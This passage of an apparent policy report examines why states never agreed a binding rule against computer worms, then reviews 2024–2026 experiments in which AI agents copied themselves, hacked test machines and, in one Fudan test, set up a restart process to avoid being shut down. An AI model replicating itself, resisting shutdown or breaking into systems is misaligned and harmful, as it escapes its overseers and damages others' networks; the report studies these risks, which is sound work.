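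Breaching the norm would have no legal consequences of its own. The victim could protest, publish its evidence, expel diplomats or impose sanctions, all of which it could do without the norm. If the attack also broke international law, the victim might be entitled to countermeasures, but that right would come from the law. The norm makes it easier to complain, because the accused state has already accepted the standard. Complaining would be harder if a worm aimed at someone else accidentally disabled a response team's computers, because the norm covers only activity meant to harm them.

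### What shows whether states comply

Most of the evidence comes from states' own accounts. Before the July 2026 meeting, the EU published a paper on how it carries out each norm (EEAS, *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session*, 2026). Canada has published a survey of its measures, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations has a checklist for its members.

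Such papers can show that a country has a response team, a law on critical infrastructure or a procedure for reporting flaws. They are much less useful for the norms about what states should not do, because a government cannot easily prove that it has never broken into another country's response team and would be unlikely to admit it if it had. In the debate on 21 July, Vanuatu's delegate asked of the norms, "how do we know they are being met?"

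Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, judges that states have often ignored the norms. His main example is the widespread planting of malicious software in other countries' power grids, transport controls and water systems. ICT4Peace, a Swiss organisation he advises, has proposed that states regularly review one another, as they do in the UN Human Rights Council, but no such system exists for the norms.

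There is even less evidence about norm K. In the July debate, Ukraine accused Russia of attacking its infrastructure, and Iran accused the United States and Israel of the same, but nobody accused another state of attacking a response team. States may be respecting the norm, or victims may not have noticed intrusions or may prefer not to discuss them. interface's *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity* suggests asking states what they have done to comply with norms F and K, which would at least produce answers to compare.

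A more modest proposal, a voluntary checklist of practical steps for each norm, has also stalled. The chair of the most recent working group drafted it, but states declined to adopt it in July 2025, partly because some thought a single list could not suit every country. The EU, the Pacific islands and many others still want to finish it. Russia is willing to discuss it but objects to anything that would turn it into "a form of reporting by some states to others".

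### The failure of 2017 and the contact directory

The expert group that followed the 2015 report broke up without agreement in June 2017, a few days before NotPetya began to spread. Its members disagreed about how international law applied to cyberattacks. The United States and its allies wanted the report to cover self-defence, countermeasures and the laws of war. Cuba's expert refused, arguing that this would turn cyberspace into a battlefield and let powerful states answer an alleged cyberattack with military force. Cuba's delegate made almost the same argument in July 2026.

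The talks split in 2018, when the General Assembly adopted two resolutions. An American one set up another small expert group, and a Russian one set up a working group open to every UN member. The two groups discussed largely the same issues at the same time, and both reached agreement in 2021. A second open working group met from 2021 to 2025.

That group's most practical result was a global directory of contact points, which opened in May 2024. Each participating government names diplomats and technical experts whom others can call during an incident. The UN secretariat sends test messages to check that the contacts still work. These checks are sensible, since ICANN had trouble with wrong contact details during the Conficker outbreak.

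Governments have so far given the directory a mixed reception, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. States did not adopt a proposed standard form for messages, so two governments still have to work out what to tell each other. Response teams had already been exchanging contact details through FIRST for more than thirty years. The directory adds a way to reach diplomats, who can discuss whether an attack came from a government. It does not include the software makers and network operators who would have to stop a worm.

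### A permanent forum

In July 2025 the second working group agreed by consensus to replace itself with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, and the General Assembly established it in resolution 80/16. The Global Mechanism is open to all UN members and meets in full session once a year. Two smaller groups discuss specific threats and how to help countries with few specialists. A conference reviews the body's work every five years.

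The disagreement over a treaty also affected this design. Russia wanted a permanent working group like the one that was ending. France, with EU support, wanted a forum focused on putting existing commitments into practice. According to interface, some states opposed a separate group on international law because it might give Russia a platform for its proposed treaty. The final structure is closer to the French plan.

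The opening session, on 30 and 31 March 2026, elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair but settled little else. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that Russia objected to how she was nominated. Russia, China, Iran and others wanted all members to approve the leaders of the smaller groups, while the EU and many others thought the chair could appoint them.

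Russia and Iran also wanted to reword an agenda item to match a paragraph of the forum's mandate that, in Iran's view, gives the forum the job of writing new norms. The session ended without agreement on the agenda or the appointments.

The first full meeting took place in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. By then the chair had appointed the leaders of the smaller groups, whose first meetings were scheduled for 7 to 11 December. Several delegations complained that objections from member states had kept outside experts from attending, and Italy said Russia had objected to four of them. The British delegate said some of the excluded experts were from the University of Exeter, whose scholars had written a handbook to help governments work out their legal positions.

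### The argument over a treaty

On 22 July delegates discussed whether states need new binding obligations. Russia argued that they do, because voluntary norms cannot guarantee that everyone complies or interprets the rules the same way. It has proposed a convention on international information security, meant mainly to prevent and settle conflicts between states. It also wants states to provide evidence when they accuse one another. The Russian association NAIIS hopes binding obligations could help stop the spread of malicious software.

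China called Russia's proposal a good basis for negotiation. Iran argued that anonymous attacks, disputes over who carried them out and the growing role of private companies create problems that existing law does not solve. Cuba complained that no impartial body can establish where an attack came from, so states can make accusations for political reasons. Venezuela also wanted a comprehensive binding agreement.

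Russia and Iran both cited the UN cybercrime convention as proof that existing law is not enough. But that treaty covers how governments deal with criminals, and states needed it because their national criminal laws differed, as the ILOVEYOU case had shown. It is not evidence of a gap in the rules that governments themselves have to follow. Cuba's complaint is stronger, as the dispute over the evidence for blaming Russia for NotPetya showed.

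Opponents of a treaty gave different reasons. South Korea said existing international law was already sufficient. The EU noted that more than 100 states had published their views on how the law applies, individually or through regional bodies. Ireland accepted that states understand the law differently but saw no sign of significant gaps in it, so it considered new rules premature. Israel thought states first had to agree on key concepts.

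France and Ukraine also questioned the good faith of the treaty's supporters. The French delegate said that the keenest of them were "trampling existing international law underfoot". Ukraine pointed out that the binding UN Charter had not stopped Russia from invading. That is a fair reason to doubt Russia's promises, but it would count against almost any treaty. A rule on cyber operations could still affect states that usually keep their commitments.

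Governments still have not agreed on whether a worm like Stuxnet violates the sovereignty of countries it infects without causing damage. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is enough. Supporters of the existing framework partly accept this. A group of 33 states led by Switzerland put sovereignty at the top of its list of subjects for the new forum to discuss.

Many smaller countries took neither side. The three people in Kiribati's delegation were between them responsible for cyber security, incident response and legal work. Its delegate said that three years of negotiating the cybercrime convention had taken nearly everything the country could spare, and that afterwards "our networks at home were not one day better defended". Kiribati did not oppose new obligations, but it wanted help applying existing law before it considered them.

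Brazil saw no contradiction between existing law and a later treaty, and thought specific binding rules might prove necessary. Cameroon was also open to such rules if a careful study found situations that existing law did not cover.

No state that favored a treaty asked for a rule against releasing self-spreading code. The speeches of Russia, China, Iran and Cuba dealt with sovereignty, attribution, data security, critical infrastructure and the conduct of technology companies. China also wanted new norms on the security risks of the most advanced AI models, but did not mention AI systems that copy themselves. Britain said that "states have the right to exercise cyber capabilities" within the limits of international law.

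The forum decides by consensus, which in effect gives every member a veto, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. Western governments can therefore stop it from starting work on Russia's treaty, and Russia can stop it from adopting a system for checking whether states follow the existing norms.

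## Why no binding rule against self-spreading code followed

At the UN session in July 2026, no state that wanted a treaty on cyber operations asked for a rule against releasing worms. Governments could have promised never to release a program that copies itself, or they could have promised to limit how far such a program can spread, to report the software flaws it uses, or to warn other countries if it escapes. No treaty specifically imposes any of these duties.

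There are at least seven plausible reasons, and each predicts something different about the history of worms.

| Explanation | What the record should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| States want to keep their own attack tools | States with large programmes resist limits even after costly outbreaks |
| Malicious code is hard to define and inspect | Attempts to define it in law fail, including in criminal law |
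| Attribution is slow | Rules follow once states can identify culprits |
| Russia and Western states disagree about content | Broad treaties fail, but a narrow rule about code succeeds |
| Private companies own the networks | Companies resist rules, or governments leave the matter to them |
| The damage was repairable | Pressure for a rule rises with the damage |
| Technical fixes worked well enough | Pressure rises when the fixes fail |

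### What a secret flaw is worth

According to *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026), most governments hack other countries to protect themselves, steal secrets or disrupt rivals. Healey and Daniel, who both worked on cyber security at the White House, describe the United States as one of the earliest and most prolific users of such operations. In 2015 the Wall Street Journal counted at least 29 governments with military or intelligence units for offensive hacking.

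These units' most valuable tools are exploits for zero-days, flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. Such an exploit works on almost every machine that runs the software, but it stops working once the maker learns of the flaw and owners install the patch. A nuclear warhead is just as dangerous after an inspector has counted it, but a government that shows a rival its exploits may lose them. The government therefore cannot easily display its exploits as a deterrent or prove that it has given them up.

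Keeping a flaw secret also leaves the government's own citizens exposed, because they use the same software and someone else may find the flaw. If *r* is the chance of that in any one year, the chance over *n* years is

1 − (1 − r)^n

In a 2017 study for RAND of about 200 zero-day exploits, Ablon and Bogart put *r*, the yearly chance that someone else finds the same flaw, at roughly 5.7%. Herr, Schneier and Morris, who studied flaws in browsers and phone software the same year, put it at 15% to 20%. Over five years, the chance rises to 25% on the first estimate and 56% to 67% on the second. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, the exploit behind WannaCry, for more than five years. Neither estimate includes the risk of a leak, which is how EternalBlue became public.

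### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The American government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which software flaws to keep secret. It published the charter for this process on 15 November 2017, six months after WannaCry. According to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), this revealed for the first time which agencies took part and what they had to consider.

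An agency that learns of a new flaw reports it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The other agencies have five working days to object. If they do, specialists get another seven to reach agreement, and after that a board votes. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council. The board includes the Treasury and the departments of Commerce and Energy as well as the intelligence agencies, the FBI and the military. Every year it reviews the flaws it has kept secret.

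The board considers how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it and whether owners would install a patch. It weighs these against how useful the flaw is for spying, military operations or police work, and whether the agencies could get the same result another way. It also considers relations with companies and foreign governments. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason to keep the flaw secret.

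People inside the system think disclosure has drawbacks. FCW quoted one as saying that "we have given up some really exquisite capabilities" to protect software users.

The public can check very little of this. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, says that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Ten were reconsiderations from earlier years, so the board had presumably decided at first to keep them. The office did not know how many of the 39 flaws the makers had patched. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, only the congressional intelligence committees learn how many flaws agencies submitted and how many they excluded from review through loopholes in the process. In 2017, a White House official said that the government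 disclosed almost 90% of the flaws it found. At that rate, it would have kept about four in fiscal 2023, but outsiders cannot check this without the classified numbers.

No foreign government has a vote either. A hospital in England runs the same software as one in Ohio, but the charter covers other countries mainly as a matter of American diplomatic relations.

AI may now be changing the calculation because it finds flaws much faster than people do. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order to create a clearinghouse for such flaws, in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists the director of the NSA, an agency that depends on unpatched flaws, among the officials who had to help set it up. The White House launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber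 vulnerabilities*, it was already operating by then and open-source software providers were taking part.

Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that the cryptographer Matthew Green expects this kind of work to leave governments with fewer flaws to exploit. In the formula above, AI raises *r*, so a secret flaw loses its value sooner.

### Who would lose most from a ban

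Official strategies include offensive hacking as an ordinary part of defence. The Pentagon set up US Cyber Command in 2009 to secure American and allied "freedom of action in cyberspace and deny the same to our adversaries". In its 2018 strategy, the Pentagon promised to "defend forward", which meant disrupting attacks at their source even outside armed conflict. Britain announced a National Cyber Force for offensive operations in 2020. Since 2021 China has required technology companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days of learning of them.

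International law generally prohibits only what states have agreed to prohibit (Chesterman 2021, *Weapons of Mass Disruption*), so the states with the largest cyber programmes have the most influence over any ban. The United States, Russia, China and Israel would have the most to give up under a treaty, but without them it would mostly bind countries that were never likely to build a worm like Stuxnet.

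Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, similarly argued in a 2011 essay that the United States would have to accept deep limits on its own operations to get anything worthwhile from other countries. He also doubted that anyone could verify that countries were keeping the bargain. Opinio Juris' *A Cybersecurity Treaty?* (2011) went further. It argued that because states can break such a treaty secretly and then deny it, the technology favours public negotiations that "trap the unwary who take the treaty seriously".

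Goldsmith later became more open to a deal. After Russia interfered in the 2016 American election, he suggested that the United States restrain itself in exchange for restraint from its adversaries. The Strategy Bridge's *Negotiating an Advance* argued that he understated the case for this idea, and that such talks would strengthen the American position. Advocates of a treaty add that the American lead is unlikely to last, so the United States could get better terms now than after others catch up.

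The history of worms supports this explanation. Neither crime treaty prohibits officials from hacking under lawful authority, and some governments may have kept quiet about Stuxnet to protect their own freedom of action. After WannaCry, the United States published its procedure for keeping software flaws secret and continued to keep them secret. No government sponsored Microsoft's proposed Digital Geneva Convention, which would have ended the practice.

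Russia, China and Iran seem to be counterexamples, since all three have large programmes and say they want binding obligations, though not on self-spreading code. If Opinio Juris is right about deniable cheating, their support for a treaty is also weak evidence of what they would give up.

Offensive programmes explain little about why no rule emerged before Stuxnet. The known culprits in outbreaks then were people like Morris and de Guzman, both students. The obvious remedy was to prosecute them, and governments wrote a treaty to do that. Offensive programmes also don't explain why governments without them have not pressed for a rule.

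The major powers would also have given up fairly little under a ban limited to worms. Spies usually want to stay unnoticed, and a program that copies itself widely gets noticed. Governments would have lost a way into isolated networks like the one at Natanz, but they could have kept most of their hacking and the software flaws they held in secret. They may have feared that a narrow ban would lead to a wider one, or that other countries would ask to inspect their tools. Still, a wish to protect their hacking programmes explains their refusal to give up secret flaws much better than it explains the lack of a rule on worms.

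### Defining and inspecting code

Borghard and Lonergan, researchers at West Point's Army Cyber Institute, make the best case that ordinary arms control cannot work here. *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (2018) identifies four obstacles.

States cannot measure one another's cyber strength. Inspectors can count warheads, but counting cyberweapons would reveal little, because a government can copy code endlessly and some tools work against only one target. The skill of a country's hackers would be a better measure, but a treaty can hardly limit skill. States also cannot predict what the next tools will do, so an agreement could be out of date before anyone signs it.

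Monitoring is harder still, because people can write malicious code almost anywhere. Inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, and they would learn how to attack those networks in the process. During the Cold War, each side could watch the other's missiles from a distance by satellite. The equivalent for malicious code is to break into the other side's computers, which may look like preparation for an attack.

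The last obstacle is enforcement. A state that detects a violation has to convince the other parties, some of which cannot check the evidence. By then the violation may be old. Choosing a proportionate penalty is also hard when the damage was only virtual.

Borghard and Lonergan do not reject all cooperation. They favour confidence-building measures, a step short of arms control, which help rivals communicate.

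Advocates reply that most of these objections concern limits on arsenals, which a treaty does not have to include. European Leadership Network's *Cyber arms control* (2020) argues that people think of arms control agreements too narrowly, and that the right approach depends on what states want to control. Helene Pleil and her colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists and also concluded that traditional methods do not fit. According to Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach*, Pleil suggested defining and punishing the use of cyber tools instead of targeting the tools themselves. Richard Clarke, whom *A Cyber Warfare Convention?* describes as one of the most important American proponents of a convention, also focused on use and wanted states to promise not to strike first at civilian infrastructure.

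A rule on use suits worms unusually well because outsiders can detect a worm's spread without searching a government's computers, as they did when Stuxnet reached 155 countries. The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* notes that nuclear limits also looked impossible to police until better sensors and new ideas about what to limit emerged. American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 from its radioactive traces. Researchers had comparable sensors for worms by 2001, when they counted the computers infected by Code Red from the traffic the worm sent to unused addresses. Those sensors could show that a worm was spreading, but not who had released it.

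Defining self-spreading code was not much of an obstacle either. In 2001, governments accepted the Budapest Convention's wording on hacking tools in rules for their citizens. "A program that copies itself onto other people's machines without permission" is, if anything, clearer than that wording. The difficulty of inspection explains why no treaty limits stockpiles, but not why states have never promised not to release worms.

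### Attribution, content and private networks

Slow attribution does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because faster attribution did not lead to a binding rule. Nobody ever identified who wrote Slammer, but governments named culprits for WannaCry and NotPetya within eight months, and states still took on no new obligation. Attribution remains part of the problem because no neutral body could judge the evidence. A joint attribution agency might help, but states would have to agree to create one.

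The dispute over content has done more to block a general treaty. Russia and China speak of "information security", which covers what people read as well as the computers they use. In a 2009 agreement with their Central Asian neighbours, they listed information that harms another country's "spiritual, moral and cultural environment" among the main threats. Western governments see that as an excuse for censorship and are reluctant to open talks whose agenda they might not control.

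A ban on worms would not need to mention content, and states mostly separated the two issues in the UN cybercrime convention. The dispute over content explains why a comprehensive treaty failed. It may also have discouraged governments from proposing a narrower one, but there is little direct evidence of that.

Private companies did the repairs because they owned the networks, but their ownership does not explain the lack of a binding rule. Governments can restrict their own intelligence agencies without a company's permission, and technology companies were among the few who asked for such a restriction.

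Private ownership may also have made governments less likely to press for a rule, because companies bore most of the losses. NotPetya's largest reported losses outside Ukraine fell on companies such as Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. Merck then spent years in court with insurers who called the worm an act of war and refused to pay about $1.4 billion.

### Damage that people could repair

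Worms cost a great deal of money, but most destroyed little, and victims generally recovered. A study of the English hospitals that WannaCry hit found no significant rise in deaths.

Pressure did rise somewhat with the damage, since the 2017 outbreaks led to accusations and sanctions, whereas Conficker had led to neither. But it was still far too weak to produce a treaty.

Technical fixes such as WannaCry's kill switch and the Conficker blockade probably helped keep pressure for a binding rule low. Slammer is the best test of how much such fixes mattered, because they came too late to slow it. Even South Korea, which reorganised its defences after the worm, took only domestic measures, and no government treated the failure to slow Slammer as a reason to seek an international rule. But Slammer destroyed no files, so it does not show whether governments would have reacted differently to a fast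 worm that did.

### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that states can ban weapons that spread by themselves, since some biological agents, such as smallpox and plague, pass from person to person. The comparison with computer worms is loose, because anthrax, one of the main agents that armies prepared, does not normally spread this way.

The convention defines what it prohibits by purpose. It bans biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification, so a laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine. A similar test could separate a worm from a security researcher's exploit. The convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States both had a veto.

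Agreement was possible partly because the United States had already given up its biological weapons programme. President Nixon announced this in November 1969, saying that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States could do without them because it had nuclear weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had also already banned their use in war. Nixon's description fits NotPetya, which spread back to Russia and damaged companies there, but no major power has publicly renounced worms.

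Sceptics think the convention's later history confirms the warning about deniable cheating. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because inspectors might learn secrets about its defences against biological attack. Borghard and Lonergan raise much the same objection to inspecting government networks.

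Advocates can point out that no government now openly defends having biological weapons, and that because a secret programme was illegal, other states could demand that Russia end it. This falls short of a working ban, but it is more than exists for worms. States also agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 without a way to verify it, which weakens the claim that they cannot agree on a rule they are unable to verify, although doing so later harmed some of them.

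### The treaties after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later radiation alarms went off at a nuclear plant in Sweden, and that evening the Soviet government admitted there had been an accident. On 26 September, states adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency. The first, which took effect a month later, requires a country to warn others at once about an accident that may send dangerous radiation across its borders. The second sets out how countries ask for and provide help.

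States could move that fast for several reasons that did not apply to worms:

- Everyone knew whose accident it was. A government cannot deny owning a burning reactor for long.
- Many countries suffered lasting harm on their own territory. Britain restricted the sale of sheep from some hill farms until 2012.
- The agency already existed and had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so the drafters did not start from nothing.
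- The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an early-warning system himself in May 1986.

The conventions also required little of states. They did not close any reactors or set safety standards. Even after Chernobyl, states accepted binding duties only for accidents at civilian plants. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, though all five recognised nuclear powers said they would do it.

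A similar rule for worms would require a government that loses control of self-spreading code to warn others and tell them how to stop it. Such a duty may already exist in principle. According to Chesterman, customary law requires a state to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not harm other countries, and to notify those that might suffer if something goes wrong. But there is no public record of Stuxnet's makers warning anyone. Doing so would have meant admitting to a secret operation while it was still under way.

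The NSA's reported private warning to Microsoft about EternalBlue was probably more useful than a diplomatic note to 150 governments. It also went out before anyone had released a worm, whereas a report made after an escape would come too late to stop a worm as fast as Slammer. Stuxnet is a better argument for a legal duty to report escapes, since it spread for about a year before outsiders discovered it.

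Chesterman also discusses space law as a model. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after one of its satellites scattered radioactive debris there in 1978. A similar liability rule for self-spreading code would let governments keep their tools but make them pay for accidents. However, it would depend on identifying the owner, and a worm is much harder to trace than a falling satellite.

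### The case that coordination was the right outcome

Some specialists would not call the lack of a treaty a failure. A patch protects a machine whether the attacker is a student, a criminal or a foreign army, so nobody has to identify the attacker first. Response teams could also start work without waiting for the least willing government to agree. Chesterman similarly argues that leaving internet names to ICANN, a private body, avoids tying the internet to one state's interests or to whatever the most reluctant states will accept.

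Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, add that a ban could do harm. They write about autonomous AI weapons, but much of their reasoning applies to worms. Such weapons are cheap and deniable, and their code, unlike uranium, can leak. A ban would not stop criminals or the most reckless states, and defenders might relax, thinking the problem was solved. Dubber and Lazar prefer to keep the tools from spreading and to strengthen defences. They also expect an arms race to push states into using autonomous weapons before testing them properly, which is a reason to want some limit on states even if a complete ban is unachievable.

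Informal agreements have occasionally seemed to work. In 2015 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets for companies. China-US Focus reports that such theft appeared to decline over the following year, though it was unclear how much of the decline the agreement had caused.

Meyer, the ICT4Peace adviser who wants states to review one another's conduct, regards the UN norms as a real achievement but doubts that governments will follow them better unless someone holds them to account. The history of worms is good evidence for his view. Coordination begins only after a flaw or a worm becomes known, so it could not protect anyone from EternalBlue while the NSA was keeping the flaw secret. Response teams also cannot ask an intelligence agency to make its future worms easier to stop.

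Coordination was probably the right response to worms written by students and criminals, whom no arms treaty would have restrained. That argument is much weaker for Stuxnet and NotPetya. Governments could have kept their response teams and also promised to limit the spread of their own code.

### What the record can separate

Definition, attribution and private ownership each fail as the main reason, and the content dispute accounts for the failure of broad treaties only.

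The effect of states' interest in their own tools is much harder to separate from the effect of the limited damage. Every worm that was made by a state or built on a state's tools caused damage that victims could mostly repair, and the governments best placed to demand a rule had programmes of their own. No case shows how they would have reacted to a worm that killed thousands of people. The record also cannot show whether demand for a rule stayed low because the worms were mild or because the repairs worked, since both would have looked the same to a government deciding whether to spend years on a treaty.

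States banned biological weapons without a disaster to prompt them, after the leading power had decided it did not need such weapons. After the Chernobyl disaster, they quickly agreed on rules that did not cover their weapons. Governments' attachment to their own weapons may therefore determine what a treaty can contain, while a disaster affects how soon they sign it. Two cases are thin evidence, particularly as both come from the Cold War, when two governments could settle most of the terms between them.

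AI may soon provide a better test of whether the major powers refuse a ban mainly to protect their secret exploits. If AI finds and closes flaws as fast as Green expects, those exploits will be less valuable, and the major powers will give up less by accepting a ban. If they still refuse even a narrow rule on worms, protecting their exploits could hardly be the main reason.

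## Experiments with AI systems that copy themselves

Since late 2024, at least five research groups have tested whether AI systems can copy themselves to other computers. In 2026, three of them got working copies to spread across test networks. In all three cases, the researchers set up machines that the system could get into and told it to spread.

An AI system that spreads needs the usual parts of a worm, as well as machines powerful enough to run its model. It also has far more to copy. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, while a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up about 54 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter.

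### Copying without breaking in

The earliest studies tested whether AI systems could copy themselves without requiring them to break into another computer. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai asked agents built on two open-weight models to make running copies of themselves. According to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of the study, Meta's model succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%, and the copies ran on a separate filesystem. The critique also found gaps in the study's statistics. In a second study in March 2025, the group reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves.

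*Self replication AI already can do it*, a summary of this research, describes another test, in which researchers told an agent to keep its program from being killed. The agent set up a process to restart the model after an unexpected shutdown. Even the same model used different methods in different runs, which would make this behaviour harder to monitor.

The Fudan agents could find their own files and get a second copy running, but they did this on a computer they already controlled, where any program can copy files. They did not have to reach a computer that belonged to someone else.

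In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks they had built to cover the separate steps of replication, from paying for computing power to keeping a copy running for long periods. They judged that the models did not yet pose a credible threat but were improving rapidly. AISI reported that models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to set up copies on it and keep their access.

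### Breaking in and then copying

Palisade Research, an American non-profit, combined the two steps in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave agents target machines running web applications with one of four kinds of flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, break in, collect login details, and start a model on the target with a copy of its own software and instructions. A successful copy could then attack the next machine.

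| Model that carried out the attack | Model it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Qwen | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Qwen | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Qwen | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Qwen | 81% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters (Alibaba) | Itself | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters (Alibaba) | Itself | 33% |

Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in about a year, but these figures measure how well they could hack and install software, since they did not copy themselves. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that commercial models cannot access their own weights, the files that hold their parameters, so the researchers had them install Qwen instead. The smaller Qwen model's 33% came from a test closer to what a worm would have to do, because that model copied itself and ran on a single graphics chip.

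The University of Toronto worm had to cross a more varied network. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and connected devices. The researchers gave each machine at least one known flaw or common mistake, such as a default password. One had the flaw that EternalBlue exploits.

The researchers used an unnamed open-weight model from 2025 without retraining it, but they built a good deal of software around it. This software divided the attack into stages, stored what the worm had found, provided guidance on known flaws, and handled the routine parts of installing a copy. After launch, the worm worked without human help. It mapped the network, looked for each machine's weak point, wrote attacks, and decided when to try something else.

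In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm on average correctly identified 31.3 flaws, took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Its copies made further copies, reaching five generations on average and seven at most. The 23.1 machines are 70% of the network, not 73.8% as the paper states. The paper's figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws.

The worm did this well by trying again. Single attempts to take control of a machine succeeded only 44% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

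1 − 0.56^n

which is 94% after five attempts. The worm fell well short of that over a week, probably because some machines were much harder than others. In two-thirds of the failures, it had found the right flaw and chosen a suitable technique but made a mistake in the attack code. The researchers expect better models to make fewer of these mistakes.

The researchers also tested the Toronto worm on three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Using public information about the flaws, the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts. Owners had months to install the patches against Slammer and WannaCry, but an adaptive worm could leave them only days. The Toronto worm did not find any new flaws, however, and would have found little to exploit on a fully patched machine with sensible settings.

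The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first and then more slowly, whereas an ordinary worm's early growth is exponential. A network of 33 machines is too small to show whether this pattern would hold across the internet.

### Finding enough computing power

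In the main Toronto runs, the researchers served all copies of the worm from a shared pool of graphics chips, so the worm did not have to set up its own model on a chip it had taken over. This let them run several test networks at once, but they acknowledge that it may have made the worm look faster than it would be if it had started from one capable machine. In a separate test with real chips attached, the worm installed the model and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts. Infected machines without a suitable chip could send their queries to machines that had one, so even a camera could serve as a foothold.

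Powerful graphics chips are much less common than ordinary computers, and their owners have good reason to notice when somebody else is using them. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked whether an AI worm could do without these chips. Their paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, looked at cheap connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens.

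The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and divided a 26-billion-parameter Google model among them, since no single box had enough memory. The model ran, but at only 0.39 tokens a second, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site. A token is a word or part of one, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take over 40 minutes. They had set up the boxes by hand.

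In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a second model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. An ordinary worm would probably fail at this step, because its author would have to prepare for each type in advance.

The test of the whole process used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. The smaller models could do individual steps but not the complete sequence. When they left notes for later copies, their success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%.

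According to 华尔街见闻, GLM-5.2 was installing a model with only 8 billion parameters. If so, it was not copying itself either, and the models it installed were probably too weak to continue the spread on their own.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. These are fair criticisms of any claim that AI worms have arrived, but Zhou and Freeman call their test simplified and say that small models still fail at the complete task. Their forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, if they keep improving at their historical rate, is more disputable. It extrapolates a trend, and matching GLM-5.2 on an easy test would not show that a small model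 could break into well-protected devices.

Even a successful worm of this kind would have little computing power for its size. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, gives the example of Kimwolf, a botnet of more than two million devices, mostly cheap TV boxes. A network that large would have about as much computing power as 40 high-end Nvidia chips. This estimate may be too high, because it assumes 80,000 tokens a second, while two million boxes in groups of 15 would produce about 52,000 at the measured speed.

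Zhou and Freeman expect such a worm to take days to double the number of devices it infects. At three days per doubling, it would grow from one device to two million in about 21 doublings, or roughly two months. Defenders would have far more time than they had against Slammer, which doubled in seconds, but they would have no central server to seize, and the owner of a television box may never install a patch.

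### What a real network would add

The Toronto network had no antivirus software, active firewall or other defences, and every machine on it was vulnerable. On a real company network, the worm would have to find the vulnerable machines among many secure ones while security staff watched for unusual traffic. The test network also had no internal barriers, and *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* acknowledges that even basic ones would have held the worm back considerably.

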